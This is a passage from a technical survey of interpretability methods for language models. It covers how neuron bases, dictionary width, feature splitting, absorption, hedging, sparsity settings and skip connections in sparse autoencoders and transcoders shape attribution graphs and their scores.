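Using neurons as graph nodes avoids the problem of retraining, but it is useful only if readers can tell what the neurons do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had been too pessimistic about this. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures seem to grow in small steps. For example, one neuron began with "iy", extended to "diy" and then included "do it yourself". The estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

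*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated topics if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. A transcoder could reasonably represent it with one feature, or with two that write the same thing in different contexts, and the two choices would give different but valid graphs.

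The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle than their meaning. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of many small MLPs (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models of different sizes need per token if their loss may rise by the same 2.9% (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. These counts cover everything the model does on a token, so a circuit for one behaviour could be much smaller. Still, neurons in these graphs will probably need more grouping as models grow.

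Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this grouping in *ADAG*. Their method puts neurons into the same supernode if they respond to the same words of the prompt and push the output in the same direction. A language model then describes each group. The method recovered the main steps of the state-capital circuit. The researchers still chose the number of groups, so the graph's level of detail depends on their choice even though its nodes come directly from the model.

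## Dictionary width, feature splitting and feature absorption

The level of detail in a transcoder graph depends partly on the width of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. Width also has other effects that make graphs from dictionaries of different sizes harder to reconcile. A general feature in a wider dictionary can fail to fire on some prompts where it should, and a single feature in a narrower one can mix two concepts.

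### Why wider dictionaries have narrower features

A dictionary with few features reduces its loss most by fitting common patterns. A larger dictionary can also fit rarer patterns, as well as combinations such as the "blue square" feature described earlier.

Some splits are easy to interpret. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how SAEs for Gemma 2 2B represent the first letter of a word. One SAE with about 16,000 features had one feature for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with uppercase "L". To find such splits, they trained a classifier to detect the letter from the best single feature, then from the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever one more feature raised the classifier's F1 score (which penalises missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03. A second feature raised the score considerably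 for L but hardly at all for N.

Other splits may not correspond to anything in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data, in which every point came from one of two clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two features, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. The training objective can therefore favor splitting even when the data has no finer structure. In GPT-2 Small, the same researchers found a binary property, concerning the position of a name in the prompt, split across at least ten features. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

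### What splitting does to nodes, edges and pruning

Splitting can make a concept nearly disappear from a pruned graph, even if its total influence on the output stays the same. Suppose a concept carries 0.30 of the influence on an output, and four other nodes carry the rest. A wider dictionary splits the concept into three features that carry 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. We prune both graphs by keeping the largest nodes until they cover at least 80% of the influence.

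| Node | Influence, narrow dictionary | Kept? | Influence, wide dictionary | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.30 | Yes | 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | Only the 0.12 |
| A | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 | Yes |
| B | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 | Yes |
| C | 0.14 | Yes | 0.14 | Yes |
| D | 0.11 | No | 0.11 | Yes |

The concept is the most important node in the first graph, with 0.30 of the influence, but ranks fourth of five in the second, with 0.12. Node D appears only in the second graph, although its influence has not changed. Someone comparing the graphs might conclude that the second dictionary revealed a different circuit.

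The code published by Ameisen and colleagues stops just before the total passes 80% instead of just after. In this example, it would still keep the whole concept in the first graph and only 0.12 of it in the second, but the new node would be C.

A higher threshold restores the missing pieces but makes the graph larger. Keeping the 0.10 piece requires a threshold above 82%, and keeping the 0.08 piece requires one above 92%. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 80% to 95% increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236.

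Edges can fragment even more. If two connected concepts each split into three features, one edge becomes nine, each with roughly a ninth of the original influence. Pruning at the default settings already reduces the number of edges about 500-fold, so it may remove many of these small edges.

All of this assumes that the three pieces are active on the same prompt. The features for "l" and "L" would rarely fire on the same token, so one of them could account for the whole 0.30 in a given graph. That graph would look as simple as before, and readers would see the split only by comparing graphs for different prompts.

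### The "during" test

Ameisen and colleagues made such a comparison with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". Their graphs often contain "say X" features, named for the word they promote. A true "say 'during'" feature should have fired on all twelve prompts, but each feature fired on only some of them. Features also appeared to become less general as the dictionary grew.

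A label such as "say 'during'" can therefore make a feature sound more general than it is. The graphs for two of the twelve prompts could have no "say 'during'" feature in common. The model might produce the word through a different mechanism in each context, or the dictionary might have split one mechanism into several features, which a reader could mistake for separate mechanisms.

The test covers only one word, and it doesn't isolate the effect of width because the larger Haiku dictionaries were also trained for longer and with a stronger sparsity penalty. Both changes could make features narrower. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that smaller dictionaries might give more general features, but they would also capture less of the model's computation.

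### What happens to the graph scores

By most measures, larger dictionaries are better. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features for their 18-layer model and with up to 30 million for Haiku. As the dictionary grew, reconstruction error fell in both models, while the number of active features per token stayed about the same in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained, with an average of 88 active features per token. The largest for Haiku left about 21.7% unexplained, with an average of 235. Automatic measures of feature interpretability also improved with dictionary size.

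Completeness and replacement scores also rose, sharply at first and then by less and less. But these scores are a poor measure of splitting, because if a feature splits into three pieces that receive the same mix of inputs and together have the same influence, both scores for the full graph stay the same. Splitting lowers them only after pruning, when Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. In the example above, the lost 0.18 would count as unexplained.

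Larger dictionaries did worse, however, on mechanistic faithfulness, which compares how the original model and the local replacement model respond to a change. The slight disadvantage mentioned earlier concerns the direction of the responses. Over several layers, the sizes of the responses diverged much more than their directions, and larger dictionaries did clearly worse on size.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization causes the errors in size. The original model rescales its residual stream after a change, while the local replacement model keeps the old scale. But this also happens with small dictionaries, so it doesn't explain why larger ones do worse. One possibility is that a dictionary with more features has more activation thresholds that a change can cross, so the two models can diverge in more places.

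### How absorption silences a general feature

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because it leaves a gap in a feature that otherwise looks reliable. It can occur when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with one feature for "short" and another for "starts with S" should activate both on that word. Activating only one would be sparser, and a small change to the two features allows this without losing accuracy.

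*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets out the argument for a simple SAE. Let $\mathbf{w}_G$ be the direction for the general concept and $\mathbf{w}_S$ the direction for the specific one, both of length 1 and perpendicular. An input contains either neither concept, only the general one ($\mathbf{w}_G$), or both ($\mathbf{w}_G + \mathbf{w}_S$). The SAE has a general and a specific ReLU feature, with encoder and decoder vectors

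$$\mathbf{e}_G = \mathbf{w}_G - \delta\,\mathbf{w}_S, \qquad \mathbf{d}_G = \mathbf{w}_G,$$

$$\mathbf{e}_S = \mathbf{w}_S, \qquad \mathbf{d}_S = \mathbf{w}_S + \delta\,\mathbf{w}_G.$$

The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the general direction has moved into the specific feature. When both concepts are present, the general feature has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the specific feature has an activation of 1. The output is

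$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{w}_G + (\mathbf{w}_S + \delta\,\mathbf{w}_G) = \mathbf{w}_G + \mathbf{w}_S,$$

which is exactly right for every value of $\delta$. When only the general concept is present, the general feature alone reconstructs the input, also exactly. But the sum of the activations when both are present is $2-\delta$, so a penalty on that sum favours a larger $\delta$. At $\delta = 1$, the general feature is silent whenever the specific one fires, and one active feature does the work of two.

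The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues also depends on the length of each decoder vector, and $\mathbf{d}_S$ gets longer as $\delta$ grows, but this does not remove the incentive for absorption. When both concepts are present, the penalty is $2\tanh(c)$ at $\delta = 0$ and $\tanh(1.41c)$ at $\delta = 1$, so with $c = 4$ it falls from about 2 to about 1. In a TopK dictionary, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

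The same algebra works for a transcoder, except that the encoder vectors use the two concepts' directions in the MLP's input and the decoder vectors use the directions the MLP writes in response. As long as the MLP writes something for each concept, the specific feature can write both outputs.

This argument implies that the training objective favors absorption, but not that training will produce it. Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the four fired independently, an SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature, the specific one, fire only when another, the general one, also fired. The SAE's general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present, and the output of its specific feature included both directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features. Since the four directions were perpendicular, absorption does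 not require superposition.

### The word "short" and the missing "starts with S" node

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the residual stream that best predicts the first letter.

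An SAE for layer 3 had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of these words, but not on "short". Another feature, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction for S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much in that direction as the general feature does.

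The "short" feature also supplied the letter the model used. Removing this feature from the activations lowered the model's score for S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6. Removing any other feature changed the score by less than 0.5. When the researchers removed the probe direction from the "short" feature's decoder vector and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So the rest of the feature, including whatever it represents about the word's meaning, hardly mattered for spelling.

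Chanin and colleagues did not draw attribution graphs, but the formulas show what one would look like. Suppose a later feature promotes the letter S by reading $\mathbf{w}_G$. For most S words, it receives an edge of weight 1 from the "starts with S" feature. For "short", with $\delta = 1$, that edge comes from the "short" feature instead, so the total input is the same but the "starts with S" node is missing from the graph.

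A reader of this graph could wrongly conclude that the model has memorised the spelling of "short" as a special case, and ordinary interventions would seem to confirm it. Setting the "starts with S" feature to zero has no effect on "short", because the feature is already zero there, while removing the "short" feature leaves the model unable to identify the first letter. Exposing the mistake requires intervening on the direction that the general feature writes instead of on the feature itself.

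The acronym graph from the first section has a similar pattern. In its simplified form, features for "Digital" connect directly to features that promote a D, with no "starts with D" node in between. Absorption could produce this pattern, but so could a model that computes the letter directly from the word.

In an SAE, a mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder can help reveal absorption, because the absorbing feature detects one concept but writes two. This check is harder to apply to a transcoder, because its features normally read and write in different directions.

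### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including several hundred public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and smaller sets they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The absorption rate is the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but for which none of the letter's main features activate and a single other feature supplies the letter information. Averaged over letters, this rate reached about 0.35 in some SAEs and was higher in wider and sparser ones.

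The absorption rate depends on cutoffs that the researchers chose by hand, and they gave no estimate of false positives. They think the rate probably understates absorption, because it misses cases where several features share the general direction or where the main feature fires weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the information about the letter to the position where the model answers.

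*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, instead measures how much of the probe direction comes from the main features and how much from others. This can detect partial absorption, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of other concepts. A broader test is useful because few concepts have a general category as clear-cut as "starts with S".

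### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary might reduce absorption because it has less room for specific features like "short", but it has a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. If a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated concepts, its feature for that concept will also include part of the other. This happens because the reconstruction loss is lower for a feature that reconstructs two concepts imperfectly than for one that reconstructs a single concept perfectly.

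In one of their artificial examples, a general concept is present in 25% of inputs, and a specific concept accompanies it a fifth of the time. The SAE has a single feature. If this feature points exactly along $\mathbf{w}_G$, it misses the specific concept in 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Ignoring the sparsity penalty and the constant terms, the best choice is about

$$0.97\,\mathbf{w}_G + 0.23\,\mathbf{w}_S,$$

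which reduces the error to 0.038. The trained SAE learned nearly this mixture, with the specific concept about a quarter as strong as the general one. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the specific concept never appears alone and so the mixed feature fires no more often than a pure one would. When two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature includes a negative amount of the second.

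Hedging would create a weak false connection in a graph. When the general concept is present without the specific one, the mixed feature has an activation of 0.97 and writes about 0.22 along $\mathbf{w}_S$. A later feature that reads $\mathbf{w}_S$ then has an incoming edge of 0.22. The error node contributes −0.22, so the total is correct, but a reader would see only that the general concept seems to support something unrelated to the prompt.

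*Feature Hedging* measures hedging in real SAEs by adding new features, because a feature for the second concept should remove that concept from the existing features. The researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the original decoder vectors had moved along the directions of the new features, compared with random directions. They used decoder vectors because, in the simple case, absorption changes only the encoder of the general feature.

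Tests on Gemma 2 2B covered widths from 128 to 65,536. Hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but no tested width was free of it. Changing the width can therefore exchange absorption for hedging.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a model may itself combine correlated concepts, in which case a mixed feature would describe the model correctly. We know the concepts are separate in the artificial example because the researchers built the data that way, but for a language model we would need other evidence of how it represents them.

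### Matryoshka dictionaries

A Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, is an attempt to have general and specific features side by side. It has several sizes nested within each other, and each must reconstruct the target without help from the features outside it. If $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, the loss is

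$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \lVert \mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right),$$

where the sum runs over the chosen sizes.

This reduces the incentive for absorption. Suppose a "starts with S" feature is in the smallest dictionary and a "short" feature is only in a larger one. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the word "short" without the "short" feature, so silencing "starts with S" on that word would increase its error. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active on every S word, and a graph would be more likely to include it.

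Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption than ordinary SAEs, but *Feature Hedging* found that they have more hedging because their smallest dictionary is narrow. Adjusting the loss weight of each dictionary size improved the balance between the two problems but eliminated neither.

The choice of dictionary sizes also affects what the method can fix. For example, the smallest dictionary in Shabalin and Piotrowski's Matryoshka transcoder has 20,480 features, and the full dictionary has 262,144. The smallest is well above the widths at which hedging was worst, although those tests used another model and SAEs instead of transcoders. But 20,480 features may be enough to include both "starts with S" and "short", and the nested loss does not prevent absorption between two features that are both in the smallest dictionary.

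As the previous section described, this transcoder was much better than an ordinary TopK one at providing features for specific word pairs. Nesting can therefore change which nodes are available for a graph, but we can't tell from this result whether absorption decreased.

Ameisen and colleagues also expect that researchers will need some kind of hierarchical dictionary, because different questions need different levels of detail. However, a Matryoshka dictionary imposes a hierarchy before anyone has checked whether the model has one. General features appear in the smallest dictionary partly because of the training method, so their presence there is weak evidence that the model organises its concepts in the same way.

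### What supernodes can repair

Supernodes handle splitting fairly well. Grouping the features with 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 restores the original 0.30 if all three are still in the graph. If pruning has already removed the two smaller ones, the group has only 0.12. Grouping features before ranking them would be safer, but it requires finding related features among many more nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge between two groups by adding up the normalized inputs that each member of the target group receives from the source group, then taking a weighted average over the target group. Members that receive more of their input from outside their own group get more weight. Averaging keeps the edge from growing stronger just because the target concept has split into more features.

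Splitting still affects interventions. In the acronym graph, the group that promotes a D in the first position has six features, while the group that promotes an A in the second has one. Reversing the sign of that one feature's activation had little effect on the output, which Ameisen and colleagues think was partly because the group was small and partly because its influence passed through another group. Setting the feature to −5 times its original activation had a clear effect. A weak response to an intervention may therefore mean that the group is missing some of the concept's features, not that the concept is unimportant.

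People usually have to group features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. Different prompts can also activate different members of the same group, so it is hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt applies to another. In the "during" test, a supernode could have the same label on all twelve prompts without containing the same features on any two of them.

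Absorption is harder to repair because the general feature isn't active, and supernodes contain only active features. A reader could put the "short" feature in a "starts with S" group, but only after discovering that it writes the letter direction. Its label and strongest examples would suggest a feature about the word "short". Supernodes also can't separate the concepts in a hedged feature, because grouping only combines features.

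### Evidence that transcoders may be less affected

The measurements of absorption and hedging described so far come from SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default, but that some changes to training can produce them. One such change assigns 16 features to each neuron and lets them fire only when that neuron is among the most active, which divides the neuron's activity among several features by design.

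Some of their other results fit this claim. As they widened a TopK transcoder for Gemma 3 4B from 32,000 to 256,000 features, the share of neurons whose output direction closely matched a feature's rose from 78% to 93%, then stayed level up to a million features. In a Gemma Scope transcoder with 262,000 features, the median neuron had two matching features, usually one for each sign of its activation. Extra width therefore seems to have given more neurons a match without giving each neuron many near-copies.

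But neuron features made up only about 1% of the transcoder with a million features. Splitting could be common among the other features without affecting the number of matches per neuron.

The "red" example from the previous section looks like a case of this. Two of the TopK features were active together on the translation prompt, and their decoder vectors combined nearly the same neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the two features may describe different parts of a continuous range, but a graph would still represent one concept with two nodes.

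The evidence on absorption is also indirect. Neuron features may fire less often than their neurons either because they have a higher threshold and respond only to the neurons' strongest activations, or because other features fire in their place on some inputs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found earlier that a neuron is nearly always more active where its feature fires than where it doesn't. This cannot settle the matter, because the comparison is insensitive to absorption. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 1% of tokens, and its feature is silent on a random third of these but otherwise tracks the neuron perfectly. If we compare a random token where the feature fires with a random token where it is silent, the neuron will still be more active on the first about 99.8% of the time, because the neuron is inactive on nearly all the tokens where the feature is silent.

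The "during" test of Ameisen and colleagues also limits how far the claim extends, because it suggests that splitting does occur in large CLTs. Both observations could be correct, since those CLTs differ from the transcoders of Shabalin and Piotrowski in size, architecture, training and underlying model.

Transcoders may also show less absorption than SAEs. A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything in the stream, including first-letter information from earlier layers, whereas a transcoder only has to predict what one MLP adds. If that MLP writes nothing about spelling, the transcoder doesn't need a "starts with S" feature, so there is none for other features to absorb. Researchers could check whether this difference matters by running the first-letter test on transcoders of several widths, at layers where the MLP does write first-letter information.

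## Sparsity, skip connections and the share of error nodes

Raising a transcoder's L0, the average number of features that fire per token, shrinks the error nodes, where tracing stops, but gives the reader more nodes to interpret.

Before pruning, a graph has roughly L0 feature nodes for every token of the prompt. With Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionaries, a 20-token prompt would give about 1,800 feature nodes for the 18-layer model (L0 of 88) and 4,700 for Claude 3.5 Haiku (L0 of 235). Haiku's dictionary has more active features but leaves more of the MLP outputs unexplained (21.7%, compared with 11.5%), probably because Haiku does more on each token, so comparing the two doesn't show how error changes with L0 within one model. Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early graphs at that level looked interpretable, not because of a measurement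 of how many features the model uses.

*Cross-Layer TopK* estimates how error changes with the number of active features in a single model, Qwen3-8B-Base. As the budget $k$ rose from 5 to 20 active features per layer, unexplained variance fell in proportion to $k^{-0.13}$, so doubling the budget removed about 9% of the error. If this trend continued far beyond the tested range, halving the error would take about 200 times as many active features. Raising L0 is therefore not a practical way to get rid of error nodes.

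A denser dictionary can also reduce what a graph loses to reconstruction error but increase what it loses to pruning. A per-layer transcoder with 64 active features in each of 36 layers would produce about 46,000 feature nodes on a 20-token prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Pruned nodes count as errors in a graph's scores, so a feature that fires but is pruned does not improve them.

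### How the sparsity rule decides which features fire

Two dictionaries with the same L0 can have different features active on the same prompt. Suppose an MLP writes three concepts on one token, with strengths 3, 1 and 0.15, and four concepts on another, with strengths 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. Each concept has its own feature, and the decoder vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

An L1 penalty adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations to the loss. For a concept of strength $s$ and a feature with activation $a$, the loss is $(a-s)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, every active feature is 0.2 too weak, and the missing 0.2 goes into the error node.

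The tanh penalty, with $c = 4$, adds close to 0.4 to the loss for any clearly active feature, regardless of its strength. Activating a feature therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces squared error by more than 0.4, which requires a strength above about 0.63. Features above that strength fire at almost full strength. JumpReLU can produce this pattern with a threshold of 0.63. TopK, with $k = 3$, keeps the three strongest features on each token.

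| Rule | Active features, first token | Active features, second token | Squared error, first token | Squared error, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 with ReLU | 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| tanh with JumpReLU | 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| TopK | 3 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

All three have an L0 of 3, but the TopK graph has a node for the very weak concept on the first token and none for the much stronger fourth concept on the second. TopK therefore tends to leave its largest errors on tokens where the MLP does the most computation. In this example, BatchTopK would drop the weak concept and keep the stronger one, because it ranks all seven strengths together and keeps the top six.

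Real features overlap, so the differences are less clear-cut in practice. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with a tanh penalty gave only modestly lower error at a given L0 than the alternatives, and they suspect other combinations could do about as well.

Penalties also make L0 hard to control. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a penalty that aims for a target number of active features, $L^*$:

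$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_0 - L^*\right)^2,$$

where $\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. The pressure towards sparsity fades as the count approaches the target. When *Cross-Layer TopK* used this penalty with a target of 360, training stalled at 452.

### Letting the budget vary by layer

*Cross-Layer TopK* fixes the total number of active features per token but not the number in each layer. It multiplies each feature's raw activation by the length of its decoder vectors, ranks the features of all 36 layers together, and keeps the top 360. The per-layer version keeps ten in every layer. With pooling, training can assign more of the 360 active features to the middle layers, whose MLP outputs are harder to reconstruct.

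The paper compared four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 32,768 features per layer, and scored their attribution graphs on the same 100 prompts:

| CLT | L0 | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

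The BatchTopK dictionary also had a budget of 360 during training. To run it on single prompts, the researchers gave each feature a fixed threshold, the average of the smallest activations kept in batches where the feature fired. Features tend to fire in bursts, so this average comes from the batches in which a feature was most active. This makes the threshold too high, most of all for rare features.

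The clearest comparison is between the two TopK versions with 360 active features. Pooling the budget reduced the unexplained variance by only about half a percentage point, but the share of influence starting at error nodes fell from 42% to 38%. The length of an error vector is evidently a poor predictor of its influence, which also depends on whether later features read the missing directions.

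The JumpReLU dictionary had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths through the graph. The way the score sums edges could also contribute. An error node combines everything missing at one layer and token into a single vector, so its positive and negative parts cancel before the score takes absolute values, whereas contributions from separate features do not. For example, if a target receives 1 from an error node and 1 from a single feature, features account for half of the input. If two features supply 3 and −2 instead, the net input is the same, but the features' share rises to 5/6. A denser dictionary can therefore score higher without explaining more, so replacement scores are safest to compare at equal L0.

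The activation function also changed the effective width. About 41% of the JumpReLU features were dead, meaning they had not fired in the last 8.2 million training tokens, compared with about 3% under TopK. This left the JumpReLU dictionary with only about 19,000 working features per layer, which may partly explain why its graphs differ from the TopK graphs.

### When the wrong L0 gives the wrong features

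Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that lowering L0 can change what the remaining features represent. They built artificial data from five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. The fifth concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE from the correct features and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each took on part of the fifth. When the fifth concept instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, those four features took on a negative amount of it.

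This is a form of the hedging described in the previous section, but here the dictionary has enough features and too few of them can be active at once. An active feature that mixes concepts can partly reconstruct a concept whose own feature is inactive. In a larger experiment with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true concepts held to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it regardless of the seed.

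An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but in fewer features. Many features were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every feature was affected at 5. SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* lowered its budget from 3,600 to 360 over the first quarter of training, which is the safer direction by this evidence.

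Such mixing, like other hedging, could add false edges to a graph, including inhibitory ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature that includes a negative "Harry Potter" component because the two topics rarely occur together. If a transcoder feature had this component, the graph for a prompt that mentioned both topics could show the French poetry feature inhibiting a later Harry Potter feature, even if the model itself computed no such inhibition.

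To estimate a suitable L0 for real models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors, which should rise when several features mix in the same concepts. It rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. The SAEs also did best near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that use only a few features at a time. The similarity measure is better for ruling out low L0 values than for finding the best one, since it changed little over a wide range in one Gemma layer. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so a single L0 may not suit every feature in a dictionary.

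Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which these results suggest is too low. It is less clear whether the transcoders used for attribution graphs have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues' 88 active features are spread over 17 layers, or about five per layer, far below 200. But a transcoder has less to represent than a residual-stream SAE, and in a CLT, features from earlier layers help reconstruct each layer's output. A suitable L0 for a transcoder could therefore be much lower, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only SAEs. Raising L0 may also make features less reproducible, since the features of denser SAEs recurred less reliably across seeds.

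### Skip connections

Part of what an MLP does may be close to linear, and describing a linear map with sparse features is inefficient. A skip transcoder leaves this part to its skip connection, the matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}.$$

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) proposed this design because an ordinary transcoder has limited rank. With 50 active features, a small change in the input can alter the output in at most 50 directions, even if the stream has 2,560 dimensions. An MLP has no such limit, and adding $W_{\text{skip}}$ removes it from the transcoder. The paper compared SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders of three sizes by how interpretable their features were and how much the language model's loss rose when the dictionary's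 output replaced the original. Skip transcoders gave a better trade-off, which the paper calls a Pareto improvement, but it did not trace circuits with them or with the other dictionaries.

McDougall and colleagues also found that skip connections reduced reconstruction error at a given L0, for both single-layer transcoders and CLTs. They then drew graphs for Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". With skip connections, fewer feature nodes accounted for a given share of the influence. This is direct evidence that skip connections change a graph, but from only one prompt.

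The edge formula shows where the linear part goes. Without a skip connection, what a feature writes passes each later MLP unchanged along the residual stream. With one, the MLP's layer also adds $W_{\text{skip}}$ times the vector it receives. Ignoring attention and normalization, the routes past the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 are

$$(I + W_3)(I + W_2) = I + W_2 + W_3 + W_3W_2,$$

where $I$ leaves the vector unchanged and $W_2$ and $W_3$ are the two skip matrices. The edge between two features sums all four routes, and each further layer doubles their number.

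Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.1 with a target feature's encoder vector. An MLP between them maps the source's direction to the target's at half strength. An ordinary transcoder could represent this step with a feature in the middle layer, and the target would then receive an edge of 0.2 from the source and an edge of 1.0 from that feature. A skip transcoder could represent the same step in $W_{\text{skip}}$, and the graph would then have a single edge of $2 \times (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.2$ from source to target. The edges into the target sum to 1.2 in both graphs, but the second graph has no node for the MLP, which contributes 1.0 of that total.

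Unlike an error node, this hidden influence comes from a matrix that is the same for every prompt, so a researcher can examine the matrix and split the edge of 1.2 into its two parts. The skip contribution also falls when an experimenter suppresses the source, whereas an error node keeps its old value. This response matches the model's only to the extent that the real MLP behaves linearly.

Tracing software could instead give each skip output its own node, or hold it constant like an error. These choices would produce different graphs and scores from the same dictionary. If the skip path is part of the edges, its influence counts as explained. Even a transcoder with no features could then get a fairly high replacement score if it had a good linear map, because it would produce direct edges from tokens to outputs. A higher score after adding a skip connection is therefore weak evidence that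 features explain more of the computation. Similarly, the graph for the "National Data Authority" prompt may be smaller simply because less of the computation passes through features.

Sparsity also affects how much of the MLP's output comes from $W_{\text{skip}}$. The sparsity penalty applies to features but not to this matrix, so training for a lower L0 increases the incentive to use the linear path. Two skip transcoders with different L0 could therefore split the same MLP's computation differently between features and edges.

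### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Published comparisons differ on whether transcoders are less accurate than SAEs at the same sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did about as well as SAEs or better, including on GPT-2 Small. But on Gemma 2, ordinary transcoders did worse than SAEs trained on MLP outputs. On Pythia-160M, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that ordinary transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs did, while skip transcoders raised it less. Architecture may therefore explain part of the difference in results.

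An SAE trained on MLP outputs also has an easier task than a transcoder, because it only compresses an output it is given. Even if it is more accurate, it may be less useful for tracing. Higher accuracy at low L0 does not mean better features either, since the more accurate dictionary in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments had the wrong features.

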